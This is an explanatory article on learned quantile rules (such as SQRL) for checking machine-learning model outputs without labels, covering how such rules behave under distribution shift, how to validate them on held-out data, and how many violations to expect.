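# Learned rules about a model's outputs under distribution shift: whether they stay valid, and what their violations show

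## What is a learned rule about a model's outputs, and what would it mean for it to stay valid?

A learned rule about a model's outputs is a statement of what correct outputs look like, which a program computes from training data. Engineers can use such rules to check a model on unlabelled data, where they cannot compare its answers with the right ones. The older practice of writing constraints by hand takes a good deal of expert time, and strict logical constraints cope badly with real data, which are full of exceptions.

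The standard example comes from driving. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents labelled street photographs from 50 cities, most of them German. EfficientPS, a neural network that assigns every pixel in a photograph to a class and distinguishes individual cars and people, ranked among the best on the Cityscapes benchmark. Yet *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph in which the network drew a box as wide as the street and labelled it a car. An average accuracy score does not distinguish a mistake like this from the many milder ones, but a vehicle's controller acting on it might brake abruptly for nothing.

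The box breaks the rule that the height of a car's box divided by its width lies between 0.07 and 2.77. At 0.07, a box is about fourteen times as wide as it is tall. Cityscapes photographs are 2,048 pixels wide, so a box across the whole frame breaks the rule if it is less than about 143 pixels tall. These bounds are loose enough that a box labeled as a car would pass even if it were five times as wide as it is tall.

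### The quantile rule

Let X be an output, such as a box with the label "car", and let φ(X) be a statistic, meaning a number computed from that output. A quantile rule puts the statistic between two bounds a and b chosen so that

P(a ≤ φ(X) ≤ b) = 1 − δ.

δ is the nominal violation rate, the share of the training data outside the rule's bounds. The car rule has δ = 0.02. According to the research group's blog, DebugML, that leaves 1% in each tail, so a is the 1st percentile of the ratios and b the 99th. In a training set of 5,000 cars, about 50 would have a ratio below a and about 50 would have one above b. (The paper gives each tail as (1 − δ)/2, which must be a mistake for δ/2, since tails of 49% would leave only 2% of the cars within the bounds.) A one-sided rule, P(a ≤ φ(X)) = 1 − δ, has only the lower bound.

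A violation is a case in which the statistic falls outside the bounds. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times the rule was applied, and coverage is one minus that rate.

Any statistic yields a rule of this kind, which covers 98% of the training data by construction, and no person has to confirm it. Naik and colleagues want rules that hold for most of the data but tolerate exceptions, that can express complicated patterns, and that a program can produce in bulk. Quantiles serve all three aims. However, the coverage is guaranteed only on the data used to set the bounds. Coverage also doesn't make a rule useful, because a statistic that varies widely gives bounds so far apart that almost no mistake falls outside them.

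### What the statistic can be

The car rule applies to a single output, and so does a rule for hospital data. SAITS, a network that fills gaps in time series, estimates missing measurements in intensive-care records. The rule limits each value SAITS estimates for the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, to between 3 and 15. Doctors use the same range, but the program found it from the recorded values alone.

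Rules on single outputs can also combine two statistics. Naik and colleagues sort the cars into four groups by their ratio of height to width and learn separate bounds on width within each group:

| Height ÷ width | Width in pixels (rounded) |
|---|---|
| below 0.81 | 20 to 1,655 |
| 0.81 to 1.16 | 14 to 614 |
| 1.16 to 1.53 | 13 to 424 |
| 1.53 or more | 3 to 243 |

A box 500 pixels wide and 800 tall has a ratio of 1.6, so it satisfies the plain ratio rule but breaks this one. The table also shows that bounds in pixels depend closely on the camera. The rules come from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and *EfficientPS* (2020) gives the size of its labelled KITTI images as 1,280 by 384 pixels. No car in such an image can be 1,655 pixels wide, so the bounds presumably refer to enlarged images. They would mean something different at another scale, whereas a ratio stays the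 same if the image is resized in proportion.

A batch rule uses a statistic computed over several outputs, such as the average number of people per image over 100 images. The share δ then refers to batches rather than individual images, so a δ of 2% means that 2% of the training batches have an average outside the bounds.

In a logic rule, the statistic measures how well a logical formula fits a batch. One such formula is "if a patient smokes, the patient has heart disease", which is false of many patients. SQRL, the rule-learning framework of Naik and colleagues, scores such formulas with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the natural reading, precision is the share of smokers who have the disease, and recall is the share of those with the disease who smoke. The rule bounds the F1 score, so it requires the formula to fit a batch of the model's predictions about as well as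 it fit batches of training data, not to be true of every patient. For heart disease, each batch held 4,096 patients.

Finally, a rule can depend on features that another network extracts. FinBERT is a language model that labels sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. To check it, the researchers ran separate networks that score each sentence for emotions and topics, and learned rules from the scores. Under one rule, a sentence is neutral if its score for "fitness and health" lies between 0.0204 and 0.0234 and its score for "news and social concern" lies between 0.0387 and 0.1408. A sentence about the Finnish online shop NetAnttila scored 0.0210 and 0.077. FinBERT labelled it positive, which broke the rule, and the correct label was neutral. Such a rule depends on two networks, and a change in the inputs can disrupt the feature extractor as easily as the model being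 checked. The categories overlap, as Naik and colleagues also count their box rules as rules on network features because a network draws the boxes.

### How SQRL generates rules

In SQRL (Statistical Quantile Rule Learning), a person first writes a schema that fixes the form of the rules, the labels and statistics they may mention, and the value of δ. In the car example, the schema is essentially "if the label is Y, then statistic φ lies between a lower and an upper bound", with a list of labels (car, person, rider and so on), a list of statistics, and δ = 0.02.

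The program then writes out every rule that fits the schema, leaving the bounds blank. Naik and colleagues call these abstract rules. One is "if the label is car, the aspect ratio lies between ? and ?", and there are others for person and rider. With m labels, n statistics and at most k statistics in a rule, writing out the rules takes time on the order of m × nᵏ, which grows quickly as k increases.

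In the last step, the program computes each statistic over the training data and uses the percentiles to fill in the blanks in the abstract rules, making them concrete. It can also drop rules whose bounds differ on a separate validation set.

For object detection, the schema listed six statistics: the aspect ratio, width, height and area of a box, the horizontal position of its centre and the vertical position of its bottom edge. Using these statistics singly and in thirty ordered pairs gives 36 rules for each of seven classes, or the 252 rules that the researchers report. The heart-disease data, with 52 yes-or-no features to combine into formulas, gave 292,129 rules, of which they kept 400. The procedure still relies on human judgement in the design of the schema, because a kind of mistake that doesn't affect any listed statistic will not break any rule.

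### Bounds from correct answers, applied to predictions

The program learns the bounds from correct answers, which for the car rule are the boxes that people drew around real cars. Of those boxes, 98% satisfy the rule. The boxes that EfficientPS draws are checked against the rule only afterwards and play no part in setting the bounds, so nothing guarantees that 98% of them will satisfy it, even on KITTI.

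The "correct answers" are labels made by people, who make mistakes. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a related system that learns from existing labels which box volumes and speeds are likely. They used it to find many label errors in data from leading commercial vendors, including an unlabelled truck within 25 metres of the recording vehicle. Even careful annotators disagree to some extent. Cordts and colleagues found that two annotators who labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images agreed on 96% of the pixels. A few bad labels affect quantile bounds less than they would affect a strict minimum and maximum, because a single absurd box hardly moves a percentile, but large numbers of sloppy boxes do widen the bounds.

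Another family of rules describes when a model makes mistakes. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) use training data to learn the conditions under which each of several networks tends to be wrong, then apply those conditions in new environments. A quantile rule, by contrast, describes which outputs are usual, so claiming that an unusual output is wrong requires separate evidence.

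### Held-out data and distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model, and here the rules as well, on the training set. They use a validation set to choose among the candidates, and a test set to check the final choice. Cordts and colleagues divided their 5,000 finely labelled images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They kept each city within one part so that a model couldn't score well by recognising streets it had seen in training. The validation and test sets are called held-out data. If they come from the same distribution as the training set, researchers can use them to check whether a rule describes that distribution or only chance features of the training sample. They can't use them to check whether the rule holds under other distributions.

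A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and its training data. Write x for the input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by splitting the joint distribution in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

and asking which factor changes.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but not P(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but a car in them is still a car. More rain or fog than the designers expected also causes covariate shift, as does a camera that begins to blur.

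**Label shift** changes P(y), how often each answer occurs, while P(x | y) stays the same. Cityscapes images contain 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles on average, while KITTI images, which show quieter suburban traffic, contain 0.8 and 4.1. Moving from Cityscapes to KITTI would be a pure label shift if people and vehicles looked the same in both.

**A changed input-label relation**, called concept shift or concept drift, alters P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared five driving datasets and found that Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. The correct label therefore depends on which dataset's definition applies.

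Real changes of setting combine these kinds of shift. In another example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for American roads and imported to Britain meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts all at once. Whether a quantile rule stays valid depends less on the kind of shift than on whether the statistic's distribution among correct answers has changed. Cars have the same shape at night, so correct boxes still satisfy the ratio rule, however badly the network performs. A busier street doesn't change the shape of each car either, but it can push the average number of people per image far outside the bounds of a batch rule. If pickups start to be counted as cars, the bounds on car length become out of date even though the vehicles on the road are the same.

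### Three meanings of "valid"

To ask whether a rule stays valid after a shift is to ask one of three things.

A rule may be valid *for correct answers*, meaning that if someone labelled the new data, about 1 − δ of the correct answers would fall within the old bounds. A quantile rule is valid in this sense on its training data by construction.

The rule may be valid *for predictions*, meaning that about 1 − δ of the model's own outputs fall within the bounds. This is the only one of the three kinds of validity that we can measure directly without labels.

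A rule may also be valid *as a sign of error*, meaning that a prediction that breaks it is more likely to be wrong than the model's predictions in general. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, define this formally for any condition. A condition is "error detecting" for a model, a class and a distribution if the model's precision on that class (the share of its predictions of the class that are right) is no higher when the condition holds than it is overall. This definition includes conditions under which precision is unchanged, which give no information about errors, so a useful alarm needs precision to be strictly lower. A condition is "distribution invariant" over a set of distributions if it is error detecting under every one of them. Their best candidates for invariance are contradictions, such as a network labeling one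 car as both Japanese and American. Such a contradiction is a sign of error in any country, unlike an unusual length, which is one only where such lengths are rare.

Car sizes show how much the meanings can differ. The average car is 3.89 metres long in KITTI and 4.80 metres in Waymo, a dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. Wang and colleagues ran a Waymo-trained detector on KITTI and found that it still drew boxes of roughly Waymo size around the smaller German cars. A KITTI-trained detector reached an average precision of 11.9% on nearby Waymo cars in plain view, compared with 85.3% for a detector trained on Waymo. When the researchers gave its detected cars their true sizes but left position and rotation unchanged, the figure rose to 77.1%, so the detector had found most of the cars but misjudged their size. Bounds on car length learned from KITTI would therefore fit Waymo's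 correct boxes badly, while the KITTI-trained detector's wrong boxes would mostly fall within them.

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a car's box to be between 3.3 and 4.6 metres long, with δ = 0.02, and a detector draws one box for each of 1,000 cars in each situation.

| Situation | Correct boxes outside the bounds | Predicted boxes outside the bounds | Wrong among those predictions | Wrong among all predictions |
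|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training city, by day | 20 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 50 (5%) |
| Same city, at night | 20 | 120 | 108 (90%) | 200 (20%) |
| Same city, loose sensor mounting | 20 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Longer cars, old detector | 600 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 592 (59%) |
| Longer cars, retrained detector | 600 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The rule is valid in every sense during the day in the training city. At night the cars are the same, so the rule still fits correct answers and its violations still indicate errors. But the detector performs worse, and its predictions break the rule six times as often as δ allows.

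With the loose mounting, the model predicts boxes of the right size in the wrong place. Correct answers and predictions both still violate the rule at the nominal rate, and a prediction that violates it is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The error rate rises from 5% to 30%, and someone monitoring the violation rate would not detect this.

Where cars are longer than in its training data, the original detector still predicts boxes of the size it learned. Because these boxes are too short, they satisfy the rule at exactly the nominal rate, and most of the few boxes that violate it are correct. Retraining corrects the errors and raises the violation rate from 2% to 60%.

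## How can a learned rule be checked on held-out data?

Held-out data can show whether a quantile rule with δ = 0.02 covers about 98% of new examples from the same source as its training data. One way to check is to learn a second pair of bounds on a validation set and compare it with the original pair, as SQRL does. Another is to keep the original bounds and count how many correct answers in the validation set break them, which is simpler and measures coverage directly.

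### Comparing two pairs of bounds

SQRL draws random batches from the training set and from the validation set, where a batch may hold a single example. It computes the rule's statistic for every batch and finds the percentile bounds separately in each set. It then calculates the Jaccard index of the two intervals, which is the length of their overlap divided by the length of the range they span together:

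J = [min(b₁, b₂) − max(a₁, a₂)] / [max(b₁, b₂) − min(a₁, a₂)],

where a₁ and b₁ are the training bounds and a₂ and b₂ the validation bounds. The program keeps the rule if J exceeds 1 − ε, for a tolerance ε that the user sets.

Suppose the training set gave bounds of 0.07 and 2.77 for the ratio of a car's height to its width, and a validation set gave 0.10 and 2.60. The overlap has length 2.50 and the combined range has length 2.70, so J is 2.50/2.70, or about 0.93. The rule passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if ε is 0.05.

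J is negative when the intervals don't overlap, but the test that Naik and colleagues print uses its absolute value. Taken literally, the test would pass the intervals 0 to 0.01 and 1 to 1.01, for which J is −0.98. Presumably J should be zero in such cases. J can also be high for one-sided rules whose bounds differ widely, because the program fills in the missing bound with the most extreme value in the data. If the widest box measures 1,655 pixels, for example, lower bounds of 20 and 40 pixels on a car's width score 0.99.

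More fundamentally, J compares the lengths of intervals on the statistic's scale and doesn't measure the share of data that breaks the rule. Suppose the training bounds on width are 10 and 200 pixels, with 1% of the boxes below and 1% above. In the validation set, 1% of the boxes are narrower than 10 pixels, 4% are between 200 and 206, and 1% are wider than 206. The validation bounds are then 10 and 206, so J is 190/196, or 0.97, even though 6% of the validation boxes break the training rule, three times the nominal 2%. The check can also reject a good rule. If the upper validation bound were 260 and only 0.3% of the boxes lay between 200 and 260, J would fall to 0.76 while the violation rate rose only to 2.3%.

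The index J also depends on how we write the statistic. If we divide a car's width by its height instead of its height by its width, the bounds 0.07 and 2.77 become 0.36 and 14.29, and the bounds 0.10 and 2.60 become 0.38 and 10. J drops from 0.93 to 0.69, although the same boxes break the rule.

Naik and colleagues did not apply even this check to the car rules. They list no validation set for the driving data and kept all 252 rules.

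### Counting violations

The direct check applies the training bounds to the correct answers in a held-out set. If k of n answers fall outside, the estimated violation rate is k/n, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved it. These are 95% intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions:

| Held-out cases | Violations | Violation rate | 95% confidence interval |
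|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% |

The last row is the car-width example with 1,000 validation boxes. The Jaccard check passed that rule, but the violation count leaves little doubt that its true violation rate is well above 2%. In the top row, four violations in 200 cases look like a perfect result because they are exactly 2%, but a rule with a true rate of 4% could easily produce the same count.

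These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but boxes from the same photograph are not. A Cityscapes image contains about 12 vehicles, and cars parked along one street tend to appear at similar sizes. A thousand boxes from 85 images therefore carry less information than a thousand boxes from separate streets, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table. Resampling whole images or drives, rather than single boxes, gives a more realistic interval.

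### How far learned bounds stray by chance

Even on fresh data from the training distribution, a rule's true violation rate will rarely be exactly δ, because its bounds come from a finite sample. Statisticians can describe the size of this error precisely without knowing the distribution's shape.

Sort the n training values from smallest to largest and call them Y₍₁₎ to Y₍ₙ₎. These are the order statistics. Let the r-th and s-th of them be the rule's bounds. Now place every value on a line from 0 to 1 according to the share of the whole population that lies below it. The training values land on this line uniformly at random and cut it into n + 1 gaps. No gap tends to be longer than any other, so each has an average length of 1/(n + 1). The rule's bounds enclose s − r of the gaps, and the total length of those gaps is the rule's coverage, C. Its average is (s − r)/(n + 1), and its full distribution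 is

C ~ Beta(s − r, n − s + r + 1),

where Beta denotes a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the result for any population. It is exact when no two values tie, and ties can only push coverage up.

If a rule's bounds are the 10th and 990th smallest of 999 training values, its coverage follows a Beta(980, 20) distribution. The average violation rate is exactly 2%, but about 95% of training samples would give a true rate between 1.2% and 3%. A rate of 2.7% on a large held-out set is therefore no sign of a bad rule, but the rate to expect on further data of the same kind is then 2.7%, not 2%.

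Bounds set from small samples do much worse. With 50 examples, even the widest bounds, the minimum and maximum, leave out 2/51 of the population on average, or 3.9%, so no bounds chosen from those 50 values can bring the average down to 2%. One time in twenty, the minimum and maximum leave out more than 9%.

The theory goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 introduced tolerance limits, which are bounds that cover at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* concerns his equation for how large a sample must be for its smallest and largest values to serve as these bounds. For 95% confidence that they cover at least 98% of the population, the sample must contain 236 examples. With 999 examples, the bounds can instead be the 6th and 993rd smallest values. Such a rule has an average violation rate of 1.3%, below the 2%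 allowed, so the added confidence makes it somewhat less sensitive. Since the positions must be whole numbers, the confidence is usually somewhat above the target. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks's method, because it makes the intervals wider than necessary in small samples.

The same mathematics supports conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to put a range or a set of labels around each of a model's predictions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) interprets one common form as Wilks's procedure applied to scores from a held-out set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same Beta distribution for its coverage.

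SQRL learned its driving rules from 855 training images. At KITTI's average of 0.8 people per image, that makes about 680 people. Many of the rules divide a class into four groups, which leaves about 170 people to set each pair of bounds. With so few people, true violation rates anywhere from about 1% to 6% would be ordinary. Cars are more common, so their bounds are more stable.

The batch rules had even fewer values. For the heart-disease data, Naik and colleagues report 67 training batches and 22 validation batches. The 1st percentile of 22 numbers lies between the smallest and the second smallest. If the batches were independent, bounds set this way would leave out between 9% and 17% of new batches on average, and the training bounds would leave out between 3% and 6%. The Jaccard check therefore compares two intervals that both cover less than 98%, and the validation interval covers much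 less. The batches were also not independent. Each held 4,096 patients, and the training set had only about 45,500, so an average patient appeared in about six of the 67 batches. Batches that share patients resemble each other more than fresh ones would, which brings the bounds closer together.

(There is some doubt about these numbers. The paper's appendix gives 6 test batches, but the results table reports 26,083 violations in total and 389.29 per batch, which implies 67. The image figures have the same mismatch. If the appendix has the training and test figures the wrong way round, the heart-disease bounds rest on six batches.)

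### Choosing among thousands of rules

So far the question has been whether one rule holds up. For three of its tasks, SQRL kept only a small fraction of the rules it generated:

| Task | Rules generated | Rules kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 292,129 | 400 | 0.14% |
| Images | 73,032 | 340 | 0.47% |
| Financial sentences | 7,878 | 158 | 2.0% |

There are exactly 200 heart-disease rules for each of two classes, and exactly 20 image rules for each of 17 classes. A threshold on the Jaccard index alone would be unlikely to produce such round numbers, so the researchers presumably ranked the rules and kept the top ones, or stopped at a quota.

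Selecting rules on a validation set makes them look better there than they are. If 10,000 rules all have a true violation rate of 4% and are checked on 500 validation cases, a typical rule will have about 20 violations, but about 100 rules will have 10 or fewer by chance. A filter that keeps only rules with a measured rate of 2% or less will select those 100, and they will still be violated about 4% of the time on new data. Ranking by the Jaccard index has the same effect, because it favours rules whose random errors in the training and validation bounds happened to agree.

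In an experiment described by Research & Development World, researchers built a dataset of pure noise, which can be thought of as 20,000 patients with 10,000 genetic variables, none of them related to cancer. When they reused a single held-out set in the usual way, 500 of the variables appeared to predict the disease.

An untouched test set avoids this problem. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) faced the opposite problem when they looked for the part of the input space where their prediction sets had the worst coverage. They tried 1,000 random directions and searched along each for the slice with the lowest coverage among those containing at least a tenth of the cases. The slice they find looks worst partly by chance, so its coverage on the data used to find it is too low. They therefore used one part of the test data, for example 25%, to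 find the slice and the rest to measure its coverage. For SQRL, one would count how often the *correct answers* in the test set break the selected rules. Without that count, one can't tell how many of the model's violations are due to the model and how many to badly estimated bounds.

Naik and colleagues require a rule to hold in 98% of the data, but this does not protect their logic rules against coincidence. Those rules only bound the F1 score of a formula, and any formula, however meaningless, has some range of F1 scores that covers 98% of the training batches. A formula linking dogs to the outdoors could qualify with scores between, say, 0.40 and 0.48. Naik and colleagues give the 98% requirement as a reason not to worry much about spurious rules, since few coincidental patterns hold that often. Their argument does work for a rule that requires dogs to be outdoors, because dogs are often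 outdoors in photographs but not in 98% of them.

### Correcting for the number of rules

A test set removes the bias from selection, but with hundreds of rules to test, some bad ones will still pass by luck. Statistical methods for this multiple-testing problem require a definition of a bad rule, which here is one whose true violation rate is 4% or more, twice the nominal rate. A rule's p-value is the probability that a rule with a true rate of exactly 4% would have as few violations as this one did. By convention, a rule passes if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

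At that level, one bad rule in twenty can pass by chance. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) gives the example of 100,000 spurious patterns, of which about 5,000 would pass. If all of SQRL's 292,129 heart-disease rules were borderline bad, about 14,600 would. There are three common corrections:

- The **Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of accepting even one bad rule below 5%.
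- **Holm's procedure** gives the same guarantee but is less strict. With m rules, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.
- The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** allows some bad rules through but keeps their expected share among the accepted rules below 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k rules with the smallest p-values.

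If patterns are selected and tested on the same data, the correction for multiple testing has to count the discarded patterns as well as the tested ones, because they also had a chance to look good. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) criticises an earlier system that corrected only for the patterns it tested after discarding weaker ones. Webb's holdout method searches one part of the data for patterns and tests the best of them on the other part. Because the test uses fresh data, the method needs to correct only for the patterns it tests.

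For SQRL, that would mean correcting for 400 rules instead of 292,129. The table shows the effect of the Bonferroni correction with 1,000 independent held-out cases. The last column gives the probability that a good rule, one with a true violation rate of 2%, passes.

| Rules corrected for | Required p-value | Most violations allowed | Chance that a good rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 29 | 98% |
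| 400 | 0.000125 | 18 | 38% |
| 292,129 | 0.00000017 | 12 | 4% |

If all 400 rules were good, Holm's procedure would accept about 47% of them and Benjamini–Hochberg about 98%. But Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, while Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence. This matters because rules built from the same features often fail together. With 5,000 held-out cases, nearly every good rule would pass at all three levels in the table.

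SQRL's batch rules fall far short of these numbers. A rule with a 4% violation rate has a 78% chance of showing no violations in six independent test batches. Even 67 batches without a violation would give a p-value of 0.065, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for a single rule, before any correction for testing multiple rules. Smaller batches would help more because they provide more values to count, but each batch's F1 score would be noisier.

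Webb generated 100 datasets of random, unrelated yes-or-no variables, so any rule found in them would be false. A program searched each dataset for the 1,000 strongest rules out of about 12 billion possible ones. Without a correction, it returned 1,000 rules for every dataset, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. It returned none with a Bonferroni correction for the whole search or with holdout testing.

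On real data the corrections were strict, but some rules still passed. In one dataset of insurance customers, an ordinary search for rules of up to four conditions found over 100,000, and the most permissive of the sound methods accepted 78. But the search had considered only very common patterns. When Webb dropped that restriction, more than 155,000 rules passed the full Bonferroni correction. Holdout testing accepted the most rules in seven of his ten real datasets, and correcting for the whole search did so in the other three. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) points out that splitting the data weakens the evidence for a rule, because each half contains only about half of the examples that support it.

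Webb's point about counting the whole search carries over to SQRL, but his acceptance rates don't, because his rules describe an association between two things, whereas a quantile rule specifies a certain coverage.

### False invariants in software

Programmers used learned rules to check software long before machine-learning researchers used them to check models. An invariant is a property that should hold every time a program reaches a certain point, such as "the result is never negative". Daikon, the most widely used tool for finding invariants, learns them from examples. It generates candidates by filling in a fixed library of templates with the program's variables, then runs the program's tests and discards every candidate that turns out false.

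Many of the surviving invariants are wrong. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) compared Daikon with their own tool, Oca, in which a language model reads the source code and proposes candidate invariants. They ran both tools on six large Java projects, sampled 50 surviving invariants from each, and rewrote Daikon's in Oca's notation. Two reviewers then judged the invariants without knowing which tool had produced each one. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third person settled the rest. Of Daikon's invariants, 38 of 50 (76%) were false in general, compared with 9 of 50 (18%) of Oca's. The 95% intervals are about 63% to 86% for Daikon and 10% to 31% for Oca, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

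Daikon already applies statistical tests to suppress coincidences, but its high rate is probably due in part to the number of candidates it tries. It reported 498,100 invariants on the six projects, against 20,518 for Oca, which asked for at most five candidates at a time. A language model can also use the code it has read to choose which properties to propose, which a template cannot do. SQRL's schemas should have a similar advantage, because a short list of statistics that an expert has reason to trust leaves less room for coincidence than every formula that can be built from 52 features.

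The 76% can't serve as an estimate for quantile rules, because a single counterexample makes an invariant false, while a quantile rule allows for exceptions. But quantile rules can pass checks for the same reason the false invariants did, which is that the tests never included an input that would have broken them. Holding back some of the tests would probably have caught few of the false invariants, since the held-out tests would have lacked those inputs too. Similarly, held-out photographs from Karlsruhe can't reveal that bounds on car length will fail in Phoenix. Finding such failures takes new kinds of input. Balestra and co-workers, cited by Arvan and colleagues, tried to generate some by having a language model write additional tests for another tool's invariants. The new tests eliminated up to 12% of the invalid invariants.

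## How many violations should be expected when nothing has shifted?

Even good rules produce violations, because a quantile rule leaves a share δ of the correct answers outside its bounds. The expected violation count is the sum of the nominal violation rates over all the checks made. If there are R rules, and a program applies rule j to nⱼ outputs, the expected count is

E[V] = n₁δ₁ + n₂δ₂ + … + n_R δ_R.

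When every rule has the same δ, the expected number of violations is δ times the number of checks, so 10,000 checks with δ = 2% should give about 200 violations.

The expected number of violations for a box depends on how many checks apply to it. Only 36 of SQRL's 252 driving rules apply to a box labelled "car", six on single statistics and thirty on pairs of statistics. Each pair rule has separate bounds for four groups of cars, but a box belongs to only one group, so it is checked against only one set of bounds per rule. A correct box has a 2% chance of breaking each rule, so it breaks 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 rules on average.

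Naik and colleagues ran EfficientPS on 200 held-out KITTI images and counted 1,561 violations, or 7.80 per image. About eleven correct boxes would produce that many (7.80 / 0.72 = 10.8). This is a calculation from the paper's figures, not a result that the paper reports. KITTI images contain 4.9 people and vehicles on average, and that many correct boxes would break only 3.5 rules. If the 200 images are typical and the detector draws about one box per object, its boxes break rules about twice as often as correct boxes should. But the paper doesn't give the number of boxes, and a few busy streets or some duplicate boxes could account for much of the difference. (The paper also speaks of "99 percentile bounds". If that means that 99% of boxes lie within the bounds, a correct box breaks 0.36 rules and it would take 22 of them.)

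Bounds learned from few examples also raise the count, because their true violation rate is above 2% on average. It is about 3% for a group with 170 training examples and at least 15% for a group with 12. Some of the seven classes are probably rare enough for this to matter.

### Rules that fail together

Most correct boxes break no rule and a few break many, because the rules overlap. Each of the six statistics has six rules, one for the whole class and five within groups. A box as wide as the street can break all six width rules, and it may also break the twelve rules on area and aspect ratio, which depend on width.

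Averages add up whether or not the events are related, so this overlap leaves the expected count unchanged. It does make the count more variable. If m rules have the same δ, and ρ is the correlation between the violations of any two of them, the variance of the count for one box is

Var(V) = mδ(1 − δ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

When ρ = 0, this is the variance of a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials. For 36 rules, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance 4.5 times as large.

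In each of the table's three cases, 1,000 correct boxes should break 720 rules on average. The boxes are independent of each other, and the cases differ only in how the rules overlap.

| Overlap between the 36 rules | Boxes that break no rule | Standard deviation of the count | Chance of 782 or more violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 27 | 1% |
| Six sets of six identical rules | 89% | 65 | 17% |
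| All 36 identical | 98% | 159 | 36% |

Suppose an engineer uses the binomial formula to set an alarm at 782 violations, expecting one false alarm in a hundred batches. With six sets of identical rules, the alarm would go off falsely in one batch in six. Real boxes from the same street are also not independent, which further widens the spread of violation counts.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once. A test at the 2% level on a gene with no effect gives a false positive 2% of the time, just as a correct answer breaks a quantile rule 2% of the time. Owen (2005) pointed out in *Variance of the number of false discoveries* that the expected number of false positives is easy to calculate, but dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance of the count, so the formula for independent tests is inadequate.

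Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, show how widely the number of false findings can vary between datasets when features are correlated. They simulated data with no real effects, and also shuffled the labels in real biological data so that any effect they found had to be false. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, more than 95% of their DNA methylation datasets gave no findings, but a few gave false findings for as many as 20% of the features tested. In metabolite data, with about 65 features, the worst cases reached about 85%. The correction increased this variation, but even at a fixed significance level, which is the closer parallel to a quantile rule, the number of false positives varied more than a binomial distribution would predict.

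The violation counts reported for SQRL also vary more than the binomial formula predicts. In its image task, 340 rules check a network's answers in batches of 256 photographs. Naik and colleagues drew the batches at random and report 7,716 violations with a standard deviation of 318. For the same number of checks and the same violation rate, the binomial formula gives 82. For the heart-disease rules, they report a standard deviation of 56, and the formula gives 26. They estimate that at most 2% of the rules in these two tasks are redundant, but rules that use the same features and predictions can fail together without being redundant.

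### Measuring the baseline count

An engineer can measure how much a violation count varies without knowing the correlations, by running the model on batches of fresh, unlabelled data from the training distribution and counting the violations in each. The average count is the baseline, and the differences between batches show the spread. The data must be new to both the model and the rules, so a validation set used to choose the rules won't work.

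The baseline batches should resemble those the engineer will later monitor. If the monitoring system counts violations over ten minutes of driving, each baseline batch should also be ten minutes of driving. If each batch were instead the same number of images picked at random from many drives, the counts would vary less between batches, and ordinary drives would look alarming by comparison. Settings such as the minimum confidence at which a detector draws a box must also stay the same, since they change the number of checks.

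Millstein and Volfson (2013), in *Computationally efficient permutation-based confidence interval estimation for tail-area FDR*, give a simple measure of the extra spread. They shuffle genetic data repeatedly and count the positive tests each time. Their over-dispersion factor is the variance of those counts divided by the variance that the binomial formula gives. The same measure works for violation counts from B held-out batches. If Vᵢ is the count in batch i, V̄ the average count, m the number of checks per batch and p = V̄/m, then

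φ̂ = [Σ(Vᵢ − V̄)² / (B − 1)] / [mp(1 − p)].

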